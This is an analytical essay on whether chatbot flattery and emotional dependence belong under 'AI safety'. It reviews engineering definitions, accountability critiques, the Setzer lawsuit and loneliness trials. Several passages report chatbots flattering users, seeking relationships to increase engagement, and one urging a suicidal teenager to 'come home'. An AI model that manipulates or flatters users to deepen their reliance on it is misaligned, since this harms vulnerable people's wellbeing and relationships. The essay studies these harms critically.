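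## The view that AI safety should keep a narrower meaning

Some people accept that chatbots can harm users through flattery or dependence but do not want to call this an AI safety problem. They belong to two groups that otherwise disagree. Safety engineers, who assess systems such as aircraft and power stations, want "safety" to keep the meaning it has in their standards. Some researchers who worry about human extinction want to reserve the term for catastrophe and loss of control. The engineers' definition could cover the worst cases of dependence, but the other group's would exclude almost all of them.

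### Safety as engineers define it

An engineer can call a chatbot unsafe without finding a fault in its training. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that some standards in this tradition also cover systems that have not failed. One of them, ISO 21448, was written for road vehicles and covers unreasonable risk from a design's limitations or from foreseeable misuse. By analogy, a companion chatbot that worked as its developer intended could still be unsafe if lonely people predictably came to harm by using it all night.

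Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing the terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They write about military AI, but their objections also apply to chatbots. They argue that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whereas safety concerns whether it hurts anyone, even when it behaves as intended. If they are right, calling dependence an alignment failure confuses what a chatbot is trying to do with whether it hurts its users.

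Some supporters of the narrower meaning also argue that no one can test a system for safety in general. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and no single test covers every kind of vehicle. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a test of emotional reliance would not show whether a companion app for teenagers was safe.

Engineers also expect someone to decide how much risk is tolerable before testing begins. Many industries use four "safety integrity levels" for this. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. OpenAI set no such limit for its emotional reliance test, and Khlaaf and West think elected representatives and regulators should set these limits, not developers.

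### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, start from much the same engineering definition and trace how people working on AI have broadened it. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Its meaning later crept vertically, to milder behaviour that might be unintended or happen only once, and horizontally, to new settings and kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online. Psychologists mostly think such creep has both good and bad effects. It can draw attention to suffering that people used to overlook, but it can also lead people to treat everyday experience as illness and make severe cases seem trivial.

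Fearnley and Habli used safety science as their baseline for measuring creep in AI. They chose it because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of it, industrial standards use its definition, and its practitioners broadly agree on what "safety" means. Under this definition, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly means death and bodily injury, but it also includes severe psychological injury such as trauma.

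The horizontal creep that Fearnley and Habli describe extended the meaning of safety to systemic injustice and to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Anyone who wants to reserve "AI safety" for extinction risk is therefore defending one of these extensions.

They attribute the vertical creep, which extends safety to distress, overdependence and poorer emotional wellbeing, partly to concern for vulnerable people, since an effect that is mild for most users may be serious for a few. The friend in the café example fits this scheme less well because she loses a friendship, which is not even a mild injury to her health. Counting her loss would therefore extend safety horizontally.

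How much the meaning of "AI safety" has crept depends on the baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people have associated the phrase with catastrophe for as long as it has existed. By that baseline, extinction is the original meaning, and users' wellbeing was added later. Fearnley and Habli's history is more convincing as an account of how an engineering term changed when AI researchers adopted it than as a history of the AI safety field.

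They describe the benefits and costs of the change without judging whether it is progress. A wider concept encourages developers to look at how different risks interact, and at the people around a system as well as its software. It could also improve safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to explain why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Most safety cases deal with physical injury. A developer whose safety case also covered dependence on a chatbot would have to define dependence, explain how it had reduced the risk, and state for whom the remaining risk was acceptable.

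On this view, a broader meaning causes quarrels within the field, gives one discipline too much work, and makes the term too broad to guide anyone. John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained after the 2023 Bletchley summit that its declaration had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "Pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti (2024) made a similar complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, asking readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off.

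Both men were objecting to horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli quote nobody who objects to counting emotional wellbeing, so they offer little evidence that vertical creep has caused the disputes they describe. Some safety specialists would accept vertical creep but not horizontal creep. *Risk of What?* (2025) advocates extending conventional safety to non-physical harms from AI but cautions against including systemic ones. This scope would probably include dependence but exclude much of the work on bias.

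Fearnley and Habli also warn that too narrow a definition would miss real harm. They recommend only that people say which meaning of safety they are using.

### Reserving the term for catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, told Albergotti that the effort to stop AI from killing everyone needs a different name from the effort to make banks' AI lend fairly. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," he said.

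David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people on Yudkowsky's side did some of the broadening themselves. He thinks that researchers worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, although the term also covered more ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. Some of these researchers later popularised "AI existential safety" because the original term had become too broad. Krueger now writes "x-safety" when he means extinction, which avoids the confusion and lets others keep using the broader term.

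Dilution matters more if time is short. Krueger thinks AI with some chance of ending humanity may arrive within a few years. Few people are trained to work on that problem, so it is a serious loss when one of them spends a year studying chatbot flattery instead.

A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025) argues that halting the development of dangerous AI would also prevent some smaller harms, or at least give people time to deal with them, while fixing one small fault in a chatbot would not stop a company from building more dangerous systems. This argument is fairly strong for someone who wants a halt, but weaker for anyone who expects development to continue, because the smaller harms will then happen anyway.

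A broad term also makes safety verdicts hard to compare. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, contrasts the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from large models. The two documents differ on what makes a model safe, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other. A chatbot might refuse every request for help with a weapon and still isolate its users. A customer who hears only that it passed its safety tests can't tell which of these risks the developer tested for.

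The political argument is that an unpopular cause can discredit others that share its name. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* welcomed the speech and proposed dropping the term "AI safety" altogether, arguing that AI is not inherently unsafe.

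Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests have tied the term "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used this to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction. He thinks early work on racial and gender bias in language models made that easier. Mowshowitz likewise thinks concern about AI ethics has been "poisoning the well". He argues that many politicians would take the risk of extinction seriously if someone explained it to them, but that they stop listening when they hear the word "safety".

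Khlaaf and West blame the same backlash on a different group, those who talk about alignment and speculative capabilities. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants, though safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. Khlaaf and West think he could do this because such talk had separated the word "safety" from engineering.

None of these writers blames the backlash on research into flattery or companion chatbots. The UK institute gave up its focus on bias when the government renamed it, but it kept studying emotional dependence. The backlash is therefore a better argument against including bias in AI safety than against including dependence.

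### Severity, ranking and scale

Even the traditional engineering definition covers some interpersonal harm. It would include a severe breakdown caused by a chatbot, which is a psychological injury, but not milder cases such as the woman who sees less of her friend and feels somewhat lonelier. For engineers, then, the dispute is mostly about how severe a harm must be to count. A definition limited to extinction would exclude even the breakdown, along with much of the engineers' own work. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) objects to that definition partly because it sidelines safety and system engineers.

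Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about dilution by separating what belongs to a field from what its members should do first. In a broad field, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it often would not prevent more. They also deny that a definition based on harm covers every value. It mostly excludes research on whether a government may legitimately use an algorithm, or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

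Their definition suits dependence less well than it might seem to. They note that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers could detect it with enough information. Both assumptions are still disputed for many attachments to chatbots.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows that people can rank a broad list of harms, though not very consistently. Each expert chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers more than emotional dependence, came eighth. It came 20th for severity, which experts rated only for risks in their own area. A company could cite either ranking to justify giving the problem more or less attention.

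The number of users is another reason to count smaller harms. If a chatbot ended a close friendship for one user in 10,000, a billion users would lose 100,000 friendships. Whether such totals are meaningful depends on how one adds up harm. Khlaaf and West describe two methods from the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. In the first, harm is strictly proportional to the total days of disability, so disabling 365 people for a day is as bad as disabling one person for a year. In the second, each further day of a person's disability does more harm than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse.

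Starr thought democracies used a mixture of the two. Under the second method, the small harms to a billion slightly flattered users count for much less than their sum. The 100,000 lost friendships still matter a great deal, because each is a serious loss to somebody. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger when a small share of users suffers badly than when everyone suffers a little.

### Whether one worry displaces another

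Much of the case for a narrow meaning depends on whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from another. If it does, adding dependence to AI safety leaves less attention for other harms, even when everyone ranks dependence as a low priority. Critics of existential risk say that talk of doom distracts people from present harms, while Yudkowsky has complained that small modern issues "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

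*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps and finds several of them doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, this would not necessarily reduce efforts against present harms.

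Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

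In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some support to the idea that existential risks distract people from immediate harms. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people across groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

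This is good evidence against the simple idea that reading about one danger makes people care less about another. It is less useful for judging the narrow view of safety. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, and the immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses but not companion chatbots. The article also reports no test of whether worry about everyday harms weakens concern about extinction, which matters to someone who wants to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophe.

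Opinion surveys also cannot show how institutions divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, expertise and regulation among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he said the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other in policy debates since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

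Researchers' time is harder to share, since a year spent on sycophancy can't also be spent on loss of control. But Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found little sign that either AI ethics or AI safety had grown at the other's expense. Both fields' shares of accepted papers rose between 2020 and 2025. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition, and the counts don't show how AI safety researchers divided their time between everyday and catastrophic harms.

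## The view that the safety label helps companies avoid accountability

While supporters of a narrow meaning worry about how a broad "safety" label affects the field, other critics argue that it helps companies avoid accountability. Once dependence is a safety metric, they say, the company that sells the chatbot can define the problem, measure it and announce that it has shrunk, while questions about how the company makes money, what users agreed to and who is to blame for harm are left out. The point about company control fits OpenAI's emotional reliance test well. The test scores don't cover the other questions, but critics still raise them in the wider debate, sometimes using OpenAI's own figures.

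### Who defines and measures dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI described its work on sensitive conversations as a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the approach with outside experts, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. The experts advise, but OpenAI runs every step. OpenAI scores replies against its own policy, so a higher score doesn't measure whether that policy is strict enough.

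The choice of definition matters because researchers outside OpenAI define the problem differently. OpenAI looks for an attachment that displaces other parts of a person's life. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, also examines "emotional deference", in which users rely on the chatbot to interpret their feelings or other people's behaviour. This deference appeared alongside relational harm 20 times, though that doesn't show which caused the other. If the woman with the café plan asks the chatbot whether her friend is envious and believes the answer, she is deferring to it. But if she still sees the friend every week, OpenAI would have little reason to count her.

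OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment also depends on how it looks for them. The company explains that a detector which finds most of the rare cases will flag some ordinary conversations too. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are heavily attached. A detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 other people, so the company reports 1,500 users, or 0.15%. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the figure falls to 1,150, or about 0.12%, although nobody has become any less attached. (All the numbers except the 0.15% are invented.)

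OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones. It has a reasonable excuse, because tests that never changed would soon be poor. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had a section on mental health benchmarks that use simulated users. But Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in a New York Times passage quoted by Deepfake Watch that the company had published rates of suicidal planning and psychosis without rates from earlier months. The attachment figure also lacks earlier rates, so readers cannot tell whether dependence is growing. Later rates may not help them much if the method keeps changing.

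### Responsibility without accountability

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), the most detailed study of how companies write about safety, found a similar gap between promises and consequences. The researchers used market-share data to choose three companies with widely used chatbots: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results, excluding duplicates, marketing and work by outside authors. The 75 documents included 38 updates on matters such as policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research documents.

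They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem normal. One researcher read a sample of the documents and drafted labels for recurring themes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". A second researcher helped revise the labels, and both tested them on more documents from each company before the first labelled the whole collection. The team then compared the patterns and looked for what the companies had left out.

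De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They found that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and spread it among many parties. Google wanted users to avoid trusting AI too much, OpenAI called for policymakers and AI providers to work together, and Anthropic invited researchers and policy experts to help. The companies were vague about who would face consequences when a model hurt someone.

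The clearest evidence is that Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, saying they might "place unfair blame" or discourage innovation. It wanted general changes only if thorough research showed that existing law, including contract and tort law, had failed. Anthropic supported regulation but wanted it to be "as surgical as possible". It also compared tests of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft, although in those industries a regulator can close the plant or ground the aircraft.

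Other parts of the study are less convincing. Google had written that leaving some far-reaching decisions to companies alone would be undemocratic. De and colleagues interpret this as strengthening Google's authority over all other decisions. If resisting regulation and asking for it both count as claims to authority, no company statement could be evidence against the theory. The search terms also included "responsibility", so it is unsurprising that the documents discuss it. Companies rarely admit liability in blog posts, so contracts and court filings would be better evidence of who pays when something goes wrong.

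The study cannot show what happened when companies relabelled dependence as a safety problem, because De and colleagues finished collecting documents in July 2025, three months before OpenAI made testing for emotional reliance standard. Some of their documents were much older, including a post in which OpenAI calls GPT-4 its latest model. Still, OpenAI's October announcement fits the pattern they describe. The company promised better replies and more testing, but it did not discuss what it owed people whom earlier replies might have harmed.

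### Safety on whose terms

Two years earlier, critics had made almost the opposite complaint, that companies were leaving present harms out of their safety work. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current products. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

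Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson did not want to abandon the term "AI safety" when they wrote "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (2023). Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped organise in November 2023 between AI safety researchers and people who worked on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. OpenAI's emotional reliance test partly meets Lazar and Nelson's objection, because a large company now treats a present harm to its users as safety work. The test does not settle who should set the terms of AI safety, because OpenAI still sets them for its own work.

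Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, had doubts about even a broad definition of AI safety. At the time of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) observed that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but that her speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI".

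In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Victor Zhenyi Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that lets communities with different aims work together from a loose shared understanding without agreeing on a precise definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, used "safety" for matters as varied as civil rights, job disruption and biological weapons. A boundary object differs from Gieryn's boundary work, which keeps groups apart.

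The vagueness of the word "safer" can help a company. When OpenAI announces that its model has become safer for people who rely on it emotionally, an engineer may take this to mean that the model breaks fewer rules, which is all the test results support. A parent may think that a child will not become attached to it, and a politician may conclude that the problem needs no new law.

But a vague word also gives critics a way into the argument. Harris asked the Bletchley summit to consider a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and said, "is that not existential for her?" Wang interprets this as asking "safety for whom?" at a meeting that mostly discussed dangers to humanity as a whole. The same question applies to the café conversation. OpenAI's test might protect the woman in it, but nobody has measured anything on her friend's behalf. Wang therefore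 wants people to treat the meaning of safety as open to dispute, so that no single group can settle it. On this account, whether the label protects companies from accountability depends on who gets to take part in the dispute.

### One case, two kinds of question

The death of Sewell Setzer III shows how much a score can leave out. Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that played the fantasy character Daenerys Targaryen. The chatbot had asked him to come home to it, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025). His mother sued, and the companies involved later settled.

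OpenAI did not make this chatbot, but a tester could run a test like OpenAI's on the conversation, with policies on both attachment and self-harm. The grader would need to see the earlier messages, because a request to come home might seem merely affectionate on its own but would be alarming if the boy had been talking about suicide. A failing score would be very useful before release, and a company could repeat the test on thousands of conversations.

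*Move fast and break people?* (Bakir and McStay, 2025) examines the design of Character.AI and the lawsuit over Setzer's death. Bakir and McStay worried that users might struggle to tell roleplay from real life, that the company had not constrained models playing "edgy" characters, and that human-like design and imitated empathy might mislead people. They proposed changes to the design and governance of such platforms. In a separate post, they added the problem of "fiduciary misalignment", which concerns whose interests the AI serves.

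The table compares the questions that arise in each kind of review. The ethical questions come from these two works or follow from them.

| Subject | A person grading replies would ask | An ethicist would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's words | Did this reply break the policy on attachment or self-harm? | Should a chatbot declare love to a child at all? |
| The character | Did the model follow the rules while playing it? | Why did the company offer this character to a fourteen-year-old? |
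| Consent | Not part of the test | Did he understand what he was talking to, and what happened to the things he confided? |
| Business model | Not part of the test | Did the company gain when he talked for longer? |
| Blame | Not part of the test | Who could have prevented this, and what do they owe his family? |
| Remedy | Did the next version score higher? | Should the company redesign the product, restrict it or withdraw it? |

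Existing companion apps already raise the questions about consent and money. The AI Accountability Lab counted 276 manipulative design features, or "dark patterns", in five popular companion apps. It also found that the apps' policies left out information that British and EU law requires, such as a valid legal basis for processing personal data. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that such products can use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into a commodity. An app could have all of these faults even if its chatbot passed every test of individual replies.

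In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games when discussing who is to blame for harm. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with its hero's suicide, and people reported more suicides among young men after it was published. A novel's characters and events are fixed once it is in print, whereas game developers can still update a game and ban some ways of playing it. AI companies have less control over what a chatbot tells each user than developers have over a game, but they choose the chatbot's initial personality, can add restrictions after release, and can monitor conversations. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though they cannot control every reply.

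The two ethical analyses differ on what users believe. Bakir and McStay worry that people lose track of what is real, while Voinea and colleagues think most users know the chatbot is a fiction and become attached to it anyway, as readers become attached to characters in novels. If Voinea and colleagues are right, Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up" would do little to prevent attachment. But they also think companies design companions to blur the line between fiction and reality, which makes it harder to blame the user.

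Ethical analysis also has weaknesses. One lawsuit cannot show how common such harm is, and engineers cannot test before a launch whether a child should have a romantic chatbot, because that question has no numerical answer. Bakir and McStay call for "safer" platforms, so they evidently see no conflict between asking ethical questions and using the language of safety. A company could publish a safety score and also answer the ethical questions.

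### Whether a score can be used against the company

Defenders of the safety label can reply that published numbers give critics specific evidence to use. The evidence supports this. Adler could complain about missing comparisons only because OpenAI had published some rates, and the second *International AI Safety Report* used OpenAI's attachment figure to estimate the size of the problem. OpenAI's tables also showed that its GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than their predecessors, a decline that a promise to care about users' relationships could not have exposed.

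OpenAI's numbers are hard to check. The best outside support comes from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied a related problem. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the laboratory found that the newer model was significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's reported progress came only from a convenient test, although the laboratory had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study. The finding did not confirm the score for emotional reliance. Anyone can use the open benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2026 to repeat a test of mental health conversations, but the prevalence estimates still come from private conversations that only the company can search.

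Publication also continues only as long as the company is willing. In an article reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler argued that transparency helps but that laws may be needed too. He noted that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to have broken promises to release safety-test data before major launches.

### Whether ethics had more force without the label

Another reply is that ethical principles achieved little before companies turned them into tests. OpenAI's record supports this fairly well. Gabriel and colleagues had recommended testing for dependence, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI tested for neither before it released the flattering update of April 2025. OpenAI had also never said publicly how anyone could hold it to account for such harm, so moving dependence into safety testing did not remove any earlier accountability.

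The same objection applies to a test that sets no limit. A company can ignore a score as easily as a principle if nobody else has the power to act on it, and OpenAI released the GPT-5.1 models despite their lower scores.

Ethicists can also write precise requirements. McStay chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, a standard for companion AI from the engineering association IEEE, which contains 29 recommendations. According to the Emotional AI Lab's summary, *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, developers should avoid sycophancy and "engagement tricks", and should design for wellbeing rather than time spent in the app. These recommendations address the business model, which OpenAI's test leaves out. The standard is a voluntary recommended practice, but the lab hopes that courts and regulators will cite it as evidence of reasonable design.

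### What outside experts decide

The last reply to this view is that companies are no longer the only judges of their own work. For its October 2025 work, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and some of them reviewed over 1,800 model responses. These clinicians helped shape how the model responds, but OpenAI chose their tasks, and its announcement mentions no advice from them about subscriptions, consent or advertising.

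Clinicians do raise these subjects when researchers give them the chance. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports professionals' views of the mental health app Wysa and the chatbot Replika. The professionals criticised paid tiers, game-like rewards, misleading advertising, and privacy policies too complicated for meaningful consent. They also feared that manipulative ways of making money could create emotional dependence. Involving clinicians therefore does not guarantee that a company will hear their objections to its business.

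The blogger pgasawa points out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that AI companies still decide who gets access to their systems, what independent evaluators may examine and how much the public learns. Transluce's evaluation, for instance, depended on special access from the companies. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worked without such access when it assessed Character.AI with Stanford clinicians in April 2025 and rated its risk "Unacceptable". It could judge the product as a whole because the company had not set the questions, but it had no power to make the company change anything.

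The evidence therefore supports the claim that outsiders take part, but not that they can overrule the company. According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's safety researchers drew on the company's earlier study with the MIT laboratory to suggest nudging people to take a break during very long ChatGPT sessions. But they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered.

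## The view that attachment is wrongly treated as a hazard, and the evidence of harm

Most of the people quoted so far agree that emotional dependence on a chatbot is a problem but disagree about whose problem it is. Some users and policy writers think adults should be free to be as fond of a chatbot as they like, and that calling this a danger, whether ethical or technical, repeats old alarms about new media. Whether they are right depends mostly on how chatbots affect people. The evidence of harm is fairly good for flattery, mixed for attachment, and thin for mental health crises.

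### The case for leaving attachment alone

Adults spend their evenings on video games, choirs, horses and difficult relatives, and nobody tests whether these make them emotionally reliant. By the same reasoning, the woman with the café plan is entitled to prefer a patient chatbot to a friend who argues with her. A chatbot that keeps steering her back to the friend imposes someone else's idea of a good life on her.

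Users made a similar complaint in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. These users attributed the harm to the model's removal, not to their attachment to it. But their distress doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them, because people suffer when they lose something good for them, such as a pet, and also when they give up something bad for them, such as cigarettes.

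*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, through diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. All 24 valued the convenience, and most worried less about privacy or being judged than when they turned to other people. Feeling in control of the conversation helped them trust it. However, the chatbots' warm, personalised language also seemed to make it easier to forget that they were talking to a machine. The study excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so it provides little evidence about the people most likely to come to harm.

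Ambrose (2026) makes the argument about old alarms in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Ambrose warns legislators against "moral panic" and advises them not to spread an "addiction" narrative or make a scapegoat of sycophancy. Ambrose thinks parents should be the first to deal with a child's one-sided attachment to a chatbot, but accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for some regulation, which should address documented harms. The argument applies with more force to adults, who are free to form bad friendships without a parent's permission.

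But the fact that an earlier panic was exaggerated doesn't show that the present one is. The argument from choice also has a difficulty, because both sides appeal to autonomy. Gabriel and colleagues objected to dependence because someone who cannot bear to leave is less free. The two sides disagree about whether a person who keeps coming back is getting something she values, which researchers can at least partly test.

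### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a 2024 paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* compared several versions of a chatbot, as Knowledge at Wharton describes. A version instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly. After 15 minutes with a version that was helpful, friendly and empathetic, people felt significantly less lonely, and the improvement was about the same as after talking to another person. Because the other versions had less effect, it is unlikely that people felt better simply from having something to do. In a further study, people talked to the friendly version for 15 minutes a day for a week and again reported feeling better.

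Those studies measured relief soon after a conversation. A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or wrote in a journal. Only the 9% drop was statistically significant.

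Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the chatbot did badly because its users could not give it anything in return. A more ordinary explanation is that a fellow student might become a real friend, whereas a stranger in a laboratory chat usually won't. This would also explain why De Freitas and colleagues found a chatbot as good as a person.

In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group asked to use AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they also spent less time with friends and family, although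 they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

The trial is large enough to detect very small effects. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget and colleagues calculated that they could detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. On one of their measures, a loneliness scale running from 3 to 9, that is about a tenth of a point if scores have a standard deviation of two points. A statistically clear result may therefore be too small for most participants to notice, but all the outcomes moved in the wrong direction.

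The cause of the change is also unclear. The researchers told people to talk about personal matters every day, which may have led them to brood. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation might prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out. The French trial had no group that wrote about personal matters in a journal, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of daily self-examination. It also did not test people who had chosen a companion for themselves.

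### Wanting more and liking it less

Hannah Rose Kirk, who had earlier described social reward hacking, led two trials with the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The participants in the main trial were the 2,028 British adults whose survey answers the institute published. Each person talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The chatbot's friendliness varied from person to person.

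To control the friendliness precisely, the researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the numbers a model computes internally that corresponds to some trait. Here the trait was seeking a relationship, through humour, claimed feelings and signs of interest in the user. While the model wrote, the researchers changed its internal state h to

h + λv,

where v is the vector and λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot sought a relationship strongly, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots are therefore already mildly relationship-seeking.

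Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern with chatbots. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with relationship-seeking chatbots reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Feelings of being understood declined, though one would expect them to deepen in a good friendship.

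The effects were strongest at moderate doses, since people found the most effusive chatbots less appealing. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political conversations, and the emotional ones increased reliance on the chatbot by nearly 9 points compared with the political ones. Reliance here included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, so a higher score does not necessarily indicate harm. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found it.

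After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". This weakens the claim that companions help lonely people, but it does not show harm. The growing sadness is also hard to interpret, because most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Feeling a little sad when a month's routine ends is very different from being unable to stop using the chatbot.

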